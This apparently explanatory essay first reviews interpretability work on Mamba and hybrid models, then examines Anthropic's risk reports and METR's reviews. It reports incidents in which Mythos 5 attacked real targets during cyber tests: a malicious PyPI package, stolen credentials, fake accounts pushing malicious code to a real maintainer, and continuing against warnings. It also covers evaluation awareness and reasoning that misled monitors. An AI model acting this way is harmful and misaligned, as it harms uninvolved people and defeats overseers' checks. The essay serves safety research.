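Transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Mamba has no such constraint, but its timesteps are unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

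Jiang and Zhang ran their main experiments on Mamba-1 models with 130 million and 2.8 billion weights and Mamba-2 models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion. For each channel or head, they measured how much the input to the timestep on boundary tokens differed from its average on other tokens. They counted a channel or head as a specialist if the difference passed a fixed threshold for the opening marker but not for newlines, punctuation or ordinary words. They call this rule a probe, although it involves no trained classifier.

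Before running the experiments, they registered their main predictions and a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, units, layers, task and random seed. They evaluated 6,048 of these and postponed two of the four tasks. Their main measure was how much an ablation raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens after the opening marker, minus the rise from ablating the same number of random units. They report loss in nats, where a rise of 1 nat means the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 37% of its previous value.

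The rule for selecting specialists finds units that matter in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In Mamba-1, ablating the specialist channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than ablating random channels in the small model, and by 2.13 nats more in the large one. In the larger Mamba-2 model, only about 5% of heads were specialists, and ablating them raised the loss by 1.84 nats more than ablating random heads. The effects also appeared on a second collection of texts.

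### A second set of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang then selected the same number of Mamba-2 heads by a different rule, taking those with the highest activation. In the larger model, each set contained 254 of the 5,120 heads. The two sets had 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share.

| Model and predicted tokens | Specialist heads | Most active heads | Specialists without shared heads | Most active without shared heads |
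|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, after the opening marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, after the opening marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Each figure is the rise in loss, in nats, beyond the rise from ablating random heads. In every row, ablating the most active heads raised the loss at least as much as ablating the specialists, so the specialists are not the only heads that matter. As with the circuits in GPT-2 small, a set of components can pass an ablation test without being the only set that would pass.

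The last two columns weaken the case for two separate circuits. In three of the four rows, one of the sets does no more damage than random heads once the shared heads are left out, so its effect seems to depend on the few heads that both rules found. Only the newline test on the larger model gives two non-overlapping sets that both matter. Jiang and Zhang added this comparison while revising the paper, so it was not part of the registered plan.

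They also studied dual heads, which respond to both the opening marker and newlines and make up 27% to 35% of heads in the two models. These heads respond to the two tokens in very similar ways, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction), but random heads matched for number and depth scored 0.82 to 0.86. Ablating the dual heads did not reproduce the specialists' effects. In the smaller model, the dual heads' measured effect on newlines was −1.08 nats when the random comparison heads could include specialists, and +0.11 when they could not. A random baseline can therefore change the sign of a result if it contains units that matter for the same task.

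### Timesteps and retrieval

If the specialist heads matter because of their large timesteps, changing the timesteps should do about as much damage as suppressing the heads. In Mamba-2, changing the timesteps moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang had used the timestep to find important heads, but how it varies with the token explains little of why those heads matter.

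The same test seems to give a different result in Mamba-1, but some of the apparent difference between the architectures comes from the strength of the intervention. In Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang set the whole timestep to zero, so the channel could neither store anything new nor forget anything old. This raised the loss after the opening marker by 3.02 nats in the small model and 1.71 in the large one. In Mamba-2, they removed only the part of the timestep that depends on the token and left the learned bias, so the head could keep working. A gentler change in Mamba-1, which set the timestep to a median value, raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats. This comparison was also added to the paper later.

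Ablating the specialists also stopped both of the largest models from retrieving a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. Successful trials fell from 30 out of 30 to 0, while ablating one random set of the same size left the count at 30. A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the correct answer's tokens was below 3 nats, or a typical probability of at least about 5% per token, so the models did not have to write the answer themselves.

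Jiang and Zhang then ablated non-specialist units whose timestep inputs were generally large. Mamba-2 could still perform retrieval, which is good evidence that its specialists do something other highly active heads do not. In Mamba-1, retrieval fell to zero again, so the specialist channels are not the only ones it needs for retrieval. The claim that the rule works in Mamba-1 therefore applies mainly to predicting the first few tokens of a text.

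### Disagreement about the sink itself

One of the registered predictions failed. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures of sink behaviour would agree with their specialist sets, with overlap above 0.4. The measures included unusually large activations, how long information survives in the state, and how often the timestep is large enough to reset it. To calculate the overlap, they took the top 10% of units on each measure and divided the number of units in both this set and the specialist set by the number in either. Across seven models, the overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, where chance would give about 0.05.

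Two researchers could therefore both say they had located the state sink in Mamba-2 and mean mostly different heads, before either had run an ablation. Jiang and Zhang respond by defining the sink through the timestep and treating the other measures as related but not interchangeable. This makes their claims precise, but their results apply only to the sink as they define it.

One proposed explanation for why Mamba-2 has fewer specialists is that many channels share one timestep, so a head may have to respond to several kinds of boundary at once. Averaging over more channels does not explain the difference. When Mamba-1's channels were put into random groups of up to 64, the share of specialists stayed at 29% to 30%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. But random groups are not the same as heads that a model has learned to use together, and the two versions of Mamba also differ in other ways. Training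 otherwise similar models with shared and separate timesteps would be a better test.

### Circuit analysis, fact editing and steering

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several transformer methods to state-space models, with varying success. Two studies from 2024 closely follow earlier work on GPT-2. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the analysis of indirect object identification to Mamba. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau adapted Meng and colleagues' method for locating and editing facts, and traced facts to Mamba's middle layers. These studies show that researchers can run the methods on a model without attention, but they are weaker evidence that the methods identify the right parts, since in GPT-J, where tracing located a fact barely predicted where an edit would work.

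Jiang and Zhang recommend rechecking the fact-editing result because of what they found in Mamba-2. However, the fact-editing study first appeared before Mamba-2 was released, and Jiang and Zhang's results raise fewer doubts about Mamba-1.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also studied factual knowledge. They disturbed the parts of Mamba's activations that vary most with the timestep and measured perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) on questions about capital cities. It rose from 40 to 231, while a similar experiment on a transformer lowered it from 121 to 79. They infer that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping parts of its activations. But at the layer they studied most closely, their criterion selected 668 of 768 parts, so it hardly narrowed down where the knowledge might be.

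The same paper reports that multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5 improves performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. It describes the selected activations as a bottleneck, but the method amplifies 590 of the 768 parts. On a test of instruction following, however, steering the chosen parts gave 72.5%, the same score as the model without steering. Steering random parts gave 67.0%, and steering other layers gave 59% to 69%. The chosen parts were therefore safer to amplify than the alternatives, but this comparison doesn't show that amplifying them helped.

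Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified Mamba designed to avoid the bottleneck, and it performed better on long texts. They made seven changes at once without testing each one separately, so the improvement does not show that the bottleneck had been the problem.

### Attention-like maps and relevance propagation

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LATIM, estimates how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's output. It takes account of the mixing of neighbouring tokens and the gate, which the matrices of $M_{t,s}$ leave out. Once a layer has mixed several tokens and applied a nonlinear function, the result cannot be divided exactly into one contribution per token, so LATIM applies the function to each token's part separately and adds up the results. The error of this approximation rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

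To test the maps, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens. A good map should connect each copied token to the original or its immediate neighbours. LATIM had an AUROC of 0.98 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.79 for maps based on the running state alone. For Mamba-1, the scores were closer, at 0.88 and 0.84. Relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards and divides it among the inputs, scored 0.40.

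Relevance propagation did better on translation, where Pitorro and Treviso compared the maps with word alignments. When each method combined all the layers, relevance propagation had a lower error than LATIM in every comparison. LATIM's best results came from choosing the layer with the lowest error, which requires already knowing the right alignment. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the task and on how researchers combine layers.

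These tests compare maps with the pattern people expect. This is reasonable for copying, because the model can't repeat a random string without information from the original. It is a weaker test for translation, where a model could take information about a word from elsewhere in the sentence. Ablating the tokens that a map highlights would show more directly whether the model depends on them.

Two studies of image models show that expected patterns and plausible maps can be misleading. Mabrok and Zafari first measured how much each patch of an image affected the final state. The highlighted patches clustered in the corners, where the model begins and ends its scans, because the state loses some of its earlier information at every step. If 90% survives each step, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps. But the classifier averages the outputs from every step, so the pattern came from their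 choice of measure. They replaced it with a measure of each patch's influence on that average.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared relevance maps for Vision Mamba, an image model, with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the maps covered almost the same areas as people's gaze, but their intensity had almost no linear correlation with it. Two maps that each spread over most of a picture can overlap almost completely and still peak in different places. Reporting only the overlap would have made the agreement look much better. Even a perfect match would show only that the map resembles human attention, not what the model uses.

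### Comparing features across architectures

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that 99.98% of features in a small Mamba model had a close match in Pythia, a transformer. They suggest that methods developed for transformers will probably transfer well. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each autoencoder feature was active. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they searched Pythia's 32,768 features for the one with the highest overlap,

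$$J = \frac{\text{tokens where both features are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}}$$

They called a feature aligned if its best match scored above 0.35. They chose this threshold after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411 out of a possible 1. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens would pass if they shared only 52 of them.

The study has no null model, which matters a great deal here. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of tokens have an expected overlap of about

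$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap score expected by chance is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, but 0.35 for features active on 52% of tokens. A score of 0.35 is therefore far above chance for the rarer features and no better than chance for the more common ones. Choosing the best of 32,768 candidates raises the score expected by chance further. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds only describe the data they observed, and that the larger Pythia dictionary may inflate the results. Shuffling the positions of each feature's activity would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

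An earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used correlations instead of overlap, also found broadly similar features in Mamba and Pythia. The two models may well learn many of the same concepts, since they are trained on similar text. But even identical features would not show that methods for tracing information between tokens transfer to Mamba, because the architectures differ most in how they move that information.

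### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine state-space or similar recurrent layers with attention, so researchers can remove one kind of component and see what the model loses. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from two sizes of RecurrentGemma and from Jamba, a model with 51 billion weights. All three then failed completely at finding a fact in a long text, even when the text and the question were repeated. According to the paper's summary, Jamba's retrieval stayed nearly perfect with about 15% of its attention heads. But according to its description of the results, accuracy started to fall much earlier, when fewer than 27 of the 32 heads in each layer remained.

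Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends only on attention and that the state-space layers contribute nothing. The ablations show that these models need attention for retrieval, but not that attention is enough, because the state-space layers kept running throughout and may prepare information that the attention heads then retrieve. Stronger evidence comes from changing what the heads could attend to in the smaller RecurrentGemma. Blocking attention to the hidden fact while the model wrote its answer reduced accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Letting the heads attend only to the fact raised it to 85.7%.

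*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies a similar finding. It ranks a transformer's attention heads by how much ablating each one harms retrieval, keeps the most important heads, replaces the rest with recurrent ones, and trains the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. If the hybrid can still retrieve information, the ranking was useful for design, even if it did not fully explain how retrieval works.

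Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, show why such ablations need controls. They studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 layers with a recurrent form of attention and 6 with ordinary attention. Removing either kind reduced its scores on a general knowledge test to about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random layers did just as much harm, so the drop in scores does not show that either kind has an essential role. Across five benchmarks, the average score was 0.202 without the recurrent layers and 0.199 without 18 random layers.

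Perplexity distinguished the components better. Removing Qwen's six ordinary attention layers raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625. The controls removed six random layers in each of five trials. In the four trials that left the first layer in place, perplexity averaged 350, so by that comparison the attention layers matter slightly more than most. The fifth trial removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. Including it raises the control average to 41,154, which would make the attention layers look unusually dispensable.

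Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison between state-space and attention paths, because each of its 36 blocks contains both. Removing all state-space paths raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing all attention paths raised it only to 17.7. In this model, ordinary prediction depends more on the state-space paths. Both removals reduced the knowledge score to about 0.23, so a researcher using only that benchmark would have missed the difference.

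### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Some changes to transformers, such as mixture-of-experts layers, also complicate familiar experiments. In these layers, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Barez and colleagues warn that patching an activation can change which experts are used in later layers. A change in the model's answer could then come from the information in the patch or from the different choice of experts. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the experiment with the original choice of experts held fixed, much as path patching holds other heads fixed. Some layers have hundreds of experts, which also makes searching for circuits much harder.

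Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. Measures based on the next token, such as the logit difference between two names, don't directly apply to them. A researcher has to decide which token to measure and at which step, and a component may matter early but not later. Barez and colleagues find that researchers still understand little about the mechanisms of these models.

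### Checks for a new architecture

Researchers applying a method to a new architecture first need to check what their intervention removes. Skipping a layer in Qwen removes its MLP as well as its recurrent or ordinary attention, while switching off a path in Falcon leaves the MLP running. Borobia and colleagues therefore advise against comparing effect sizes between the two models. The names of interventions can hide such differences, as they did for the timesteps in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

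Random controls also need to suit the architecture. Units matched only by number may be much less active than the units under study, or may leave out a layer that the whole model depends on. Researchers can reveal such problems by making several random draws and reporting each one separately. To claim that a model uses one mechanism for a task, they should also select units by a second rule and ablate the units that only one of the rules picked. Jiang and Zhang estimate that this check takes just two more ablation runs in their setting.

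A company that uses a probe only as an alarm can skip most of these checks, but it has to retrain the probe and measure its error rates on the new model. If the company cites a circuit from a transformer as evidence about how a hybrid reaches its decisions, it has to retest the circuit in the hybrid, because the components that implemented it may not exist there.

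## Internal evidence in Anthropic's release and risk documents

Most of the studies described so far did not affect whether anyone released a model. Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability tests in its release documents in September 2025, in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card describes how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In July 2026 one of those models attacked real people during a test, and investigators had to work out why from its behaviour, its written reasoning and some internal evidence.

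### Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5

According to the Transformer news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier Claude models at recognising tests. This made it hard to tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when it suspected somebody was watching.

Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training and inhibited those associated with evaluation awareness. They then measured how this affected the model's behavior in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits.

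The simplest experiment of this kind steers the model away from a direction associated with recognising a test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. As with Elazar and colleagues' removal test on BERT, researchers need a control in which they suppress some other direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of honeypots normally, in 10% with the test-recognition direction suppressed and in 4% with a control direction suppressed. Test recognition then accounts for at most 6 of the 8 extra percentage points.

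Random directions make a weak control, because the network may hardly use them. A harder test suppresses other features that are about as active on the same prompts. Even with a good control, a direction that separates honeypots from ordinary conversations may partly represent "something is wrong here", because honeypots tend to be strange and ethically fraught. Suppressing it could make a model less careful even if the model never recognised a test. If suppression doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is also ambiguous, because some awareness of being tested may remain.

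The internal evidence had little formal weight in the release decision. Anthropic had to choose an AI Safety Level, a set of protections that becomes stricter as models become more dangerous. It chose Level 3 because, in automated tests of weapons knowledge, cybersecurity and autonomous research, Sonnet 4.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 on many evaluations but stayed well below the Level 4 thresholds. For each test, Anthropic used the best score that any version of the model achieved during training. The level depends on what a model can do, whereas evaluation awareness affects what it tends to do, so an alarming result from the suppression experiments would not have changed the level. It could still have influenced Anthropic's broader judgement, because the company says that all the testing in the card informed the release.

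### Later models and their reviewers

In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received the full text and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but called for more analysis in places.

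Transformer reported that the next major model, Mythos Preview, seemed to recognise tests even more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Behavioural tests were therefore becoming harder to interpret just as more depended on them, which is when internal evidence should be most valuable, if it is reliable.

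Outside evaluators have usually been unable to check this kind of evidence. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's (2026) summary of its pre-release assessment. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run its own tests, with access to the model's written reasoning. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is black-box access plus some outside-the-box information. METR may not have needed more to assess whether the model could do AI research, but nobody could use this access to repeat a suppression experiment.

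### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains the company's most explicit argument about hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend and have not found. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and in the report it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low".

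Claim 3 of the argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic treats pervasive misalignment separately from the kind that appears only in some contexts, which Claim 4 covers. Four narrower claims support Claim 3:

| Claim | Reason for doubting that the models are misaligned | Anthropic's judgement of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
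| 3.2 | Experience with training processes designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The specific processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four judgements is as strong as the "very unlikely" they are meant to support, so the conclusion depends on combining them. That works well if they are independent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models would have found severe misalignment, so a blind spot in the assessment methods would weaken both Claim 3.1 and Claim 3.4.

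The second claim appears to develop a point from the earlier February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models" among its reasons. If misalignment is hard to create on purpose, it should be less likely to arise by accident. But researchers have made models that hide a trigger or sabotage work, including the code-writing model and the three sabotaging models in Treutlein and colleagues' blind test. These examples show that such models are possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

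Internal evidence belongs mainly under Claim 3.4. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic placed its work on internals within the alignment assessment, next to behavioural audits, outside testing and reports from early use. Without the internal evidence, the first three claims and the behavioural part of the fourth would remain. Internal evidence matters most for a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, since behavioural evidence cannot easily distinguish it from a model that always behaves well. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

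The earlier calculation for a search that finds nothing also shows why internal methods need to catch cases that behavioural tests miss. If the probability of hidden misalignment is 10% before the assessment and behavioural tests would reveal half of all cases, a model that passes them has a 5.3% chance of being misaligned. If internal methods catch 30% of the cases that behavioural tests miss, passing both lowers the probability to 3.7%. If they catch 90%, it falls to about 0.6%. A method's overall detection rate may not accurately predict how many of these missed cases it would catch, since AuditBench's internal tools helped most on the models that were already easiest to catch.

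Claim 3 is more important because Anthropic has the least confidence in the safeguards that would apply if it were wrong. In the other claims, Anthropic considers harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

### METR's verdict

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

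This makes the argument rely more on something like Anthropic's Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals are, so the conclusion would hold even if all the internal evidence were worthless. But capabilities are also the part of the argument that changes fastest. As they grow, the argument will have to rely more on Claim 3, and METR found the evidence for that claim inadequate.

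Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could assess only Anthropic's account of its experiments. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

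Later agreements have given METR more access, but the public doesn't always get more evidence as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know the public evidence is incomplete, but they have to trust METR's reading of the rest.

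### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation.

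In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. Its researchers wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described all this as a simulation in its written reasoning.

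Most of the evidence against that account is behavioural. The researchers edited what the model had seen at points in the transcript and reran it from there. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

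The internal evidence added little to the conclusion that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, which the behavioural experiments were enough to support. Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the analyses weakly suggested that the model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. Anthropic's wording is suitably cautious, and it describes its overall ratings of the transcripts as subjective.

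Better internal evidence would be useful because a model's written reasoning can mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. A probe for "this target is real" would not rely on the written reasoning, but it would help only if the model still represented the target as real internally, despite the bias in that reasoning.

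### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser describes activations in words. Researchers take an activation from the model under study and insert it into a second language model, often a copy of the first, where a word's vector would normally go. They train the second model to write what the activation contains or to answer questions about it, as the activation oracles in the auditing games did. An investigator could take activations from the moment when Mythos 5 uploaded the package and ask whether they represent PyPI as real.

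With a verbaliser, nobody has to choose a concept in advance or interpret thousands of features, but a language model can write a plausible description of anything. If the verbaliser learns from other activations that the text concerns a hacking exercise, it may add "the model suspects that this is a test" because such remarks are common in text about hacking exercises. It can also use the extensive information about the prompt in the activations to guess what the model under study is thinking. In either case, the description may be true even though the verbaliser did not read the model's belief.

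As with a probe used as an alarm, the value of a verbaliser's report depends on how often the verbaliser produces it when it is false. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model privately recognised a real target, and a verbaliser reports that it did. If the verbaliser produces this report in 40% of true cases and 35% of false ones, the probability rises only to about 11%. If the false-positive rate were 4% instead, the probability would rise to about 53%. Readers cannot tell from a fluent description which rate applies.

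Researchers can estimate the false-report rate with null models like those used for probes. They can give the verbaliser activations from similar transcripts in which the target really was simulated, or swap activations between transcripts and see whether the description follows the activation. They can also give a second model only the text of the transcript and ask it to guess the description. If it produces the same descriptions, the activations have added nothing. A claim that passes these tests is still only about what information is present, not whether the model acted on it.

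### The attack on a software maintainer

In a separate incident the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

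In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a project run by a developer uninvolved in the test, then created fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never approved the code, and the model kept trying until it reached its token limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

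AISI's researchers then tested what the model would have done with better information (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue in a simulated environment and, separately, asked it about the situation.

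After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. This mismatch between what the model said and did resembles the gap between Qwen's hazard probe and its triage answers, but both measurements here are of the model's outputs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

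Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave reasons that were not evidence either way. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human developers who use AI assistants have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Every one they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models.

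The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and any model that concluded otherwise had to rely on bad arguments. A matched case with a simulated target would show whether Mythos 5 makes similar errors in the other direction. The comparison between models is more persuasive because they all faced the same facts.

### Training or awareness of the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

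| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking, in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
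| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low rate does not always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 have much better results in both columns. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of this improvement came from training.

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed to the fall in attacks, XenoSpectrum reports. Anthropic's September investigation provides some support. When the company added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, biased reasoning fell on an evaluation kept separate from training. Because this was an experiment and not just a trend across releases, it is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but it does not show how much of the fall in attacks the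 training explains.

Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of being tested could also explain the fall in attack rates. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose correctly 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. The researchers therefore cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

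They distinguish this from simulation awareness. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than in real use, while one that thinks its environment is fake may behave worse because it expects no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people, though the attacks were still outside its instructions. Both kinds of awareness can occur in the same run.

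Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident suggests that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In AISI's runs, they attempted a delivery 1% of the time or less. A reader who saw only AISI's table would expect them to behave far better in Anthropic's test than they did, though the figures are not directly comparable because the scenarios and definitions of harm differ.

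By a rough calculation, awareness alone could explain the newer models' lower attack rates only if they recognised the test in nearly every run, though much of the time they could do so without saying it. Suppose Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5 whenever it did not recognise a test, and never when it did. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 1%. For Mythos 5.1, the figure is 99.5%. If the newer models' underlying rate were closer to Opus 4.8's 8%, Opus 5 would need to recognise the test in only about 88% of runs, but then something other than awareness would explain most of the difference from Mythos 5.

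### Internal evidence that could decide between them

A probe could measure evaluation awareness that the model doesn't verbalise. Researchers would train it on examples where a test and a real task look equally suspicious, set a threshold on ordinary cybersecurity work, and apply it to AISI's runs. If the probe found awareness in half of Opus 5's runs and the model behaved equally well in the other half, that would be strong evidence against awareness as the explanation for its good behaviour. If it found awareness in nearly all the runs, the explanation would remain possible but unproven, since a model can recognise a test and refuse for other reasons.

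A stronger test would repeat the experiment that Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could suppress evaluation awareness in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, rerun the 100 scenarios, and compare the number of attacks with the number after suppressing other features of similar activity. They would also need to show that the suppression had worked, for instance by asking the models afterwards what the test was for. If the attack rate stayed near 1%, that would be good evidence that the models had become safer in this kind of situation. If it rose towards 60%, most of the improvement would depend on the models recognising the test.

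The reverse experiment would help to check the result. Mythos 5 rarely mentions alignment tests, so researchers could strengthen the awareness representation in that model and see whether its 60% figure falls. If it did not, the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors would be hard to attribute to that representation alone. Researchers would also need to leave simulation awareness unchanged. A direction that mixes the two could make a model think that both the test and its victims were real, and these two beliefs should have opposite effects on its behaviour.

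Training and test awareness may both have reduced the attacks. If alignment exercises resemble tests, training on them could teach a model to behave well by teaching it to notice tests. The improvement might then disappear in settings that look nothing like an exercise. The suppression experiment can detect this, but it can't show what training would have achieved without teaching the model to notice tests. To find that out, Anthropic would have to train otherwise similar models with different exercises and test the awareness of each.

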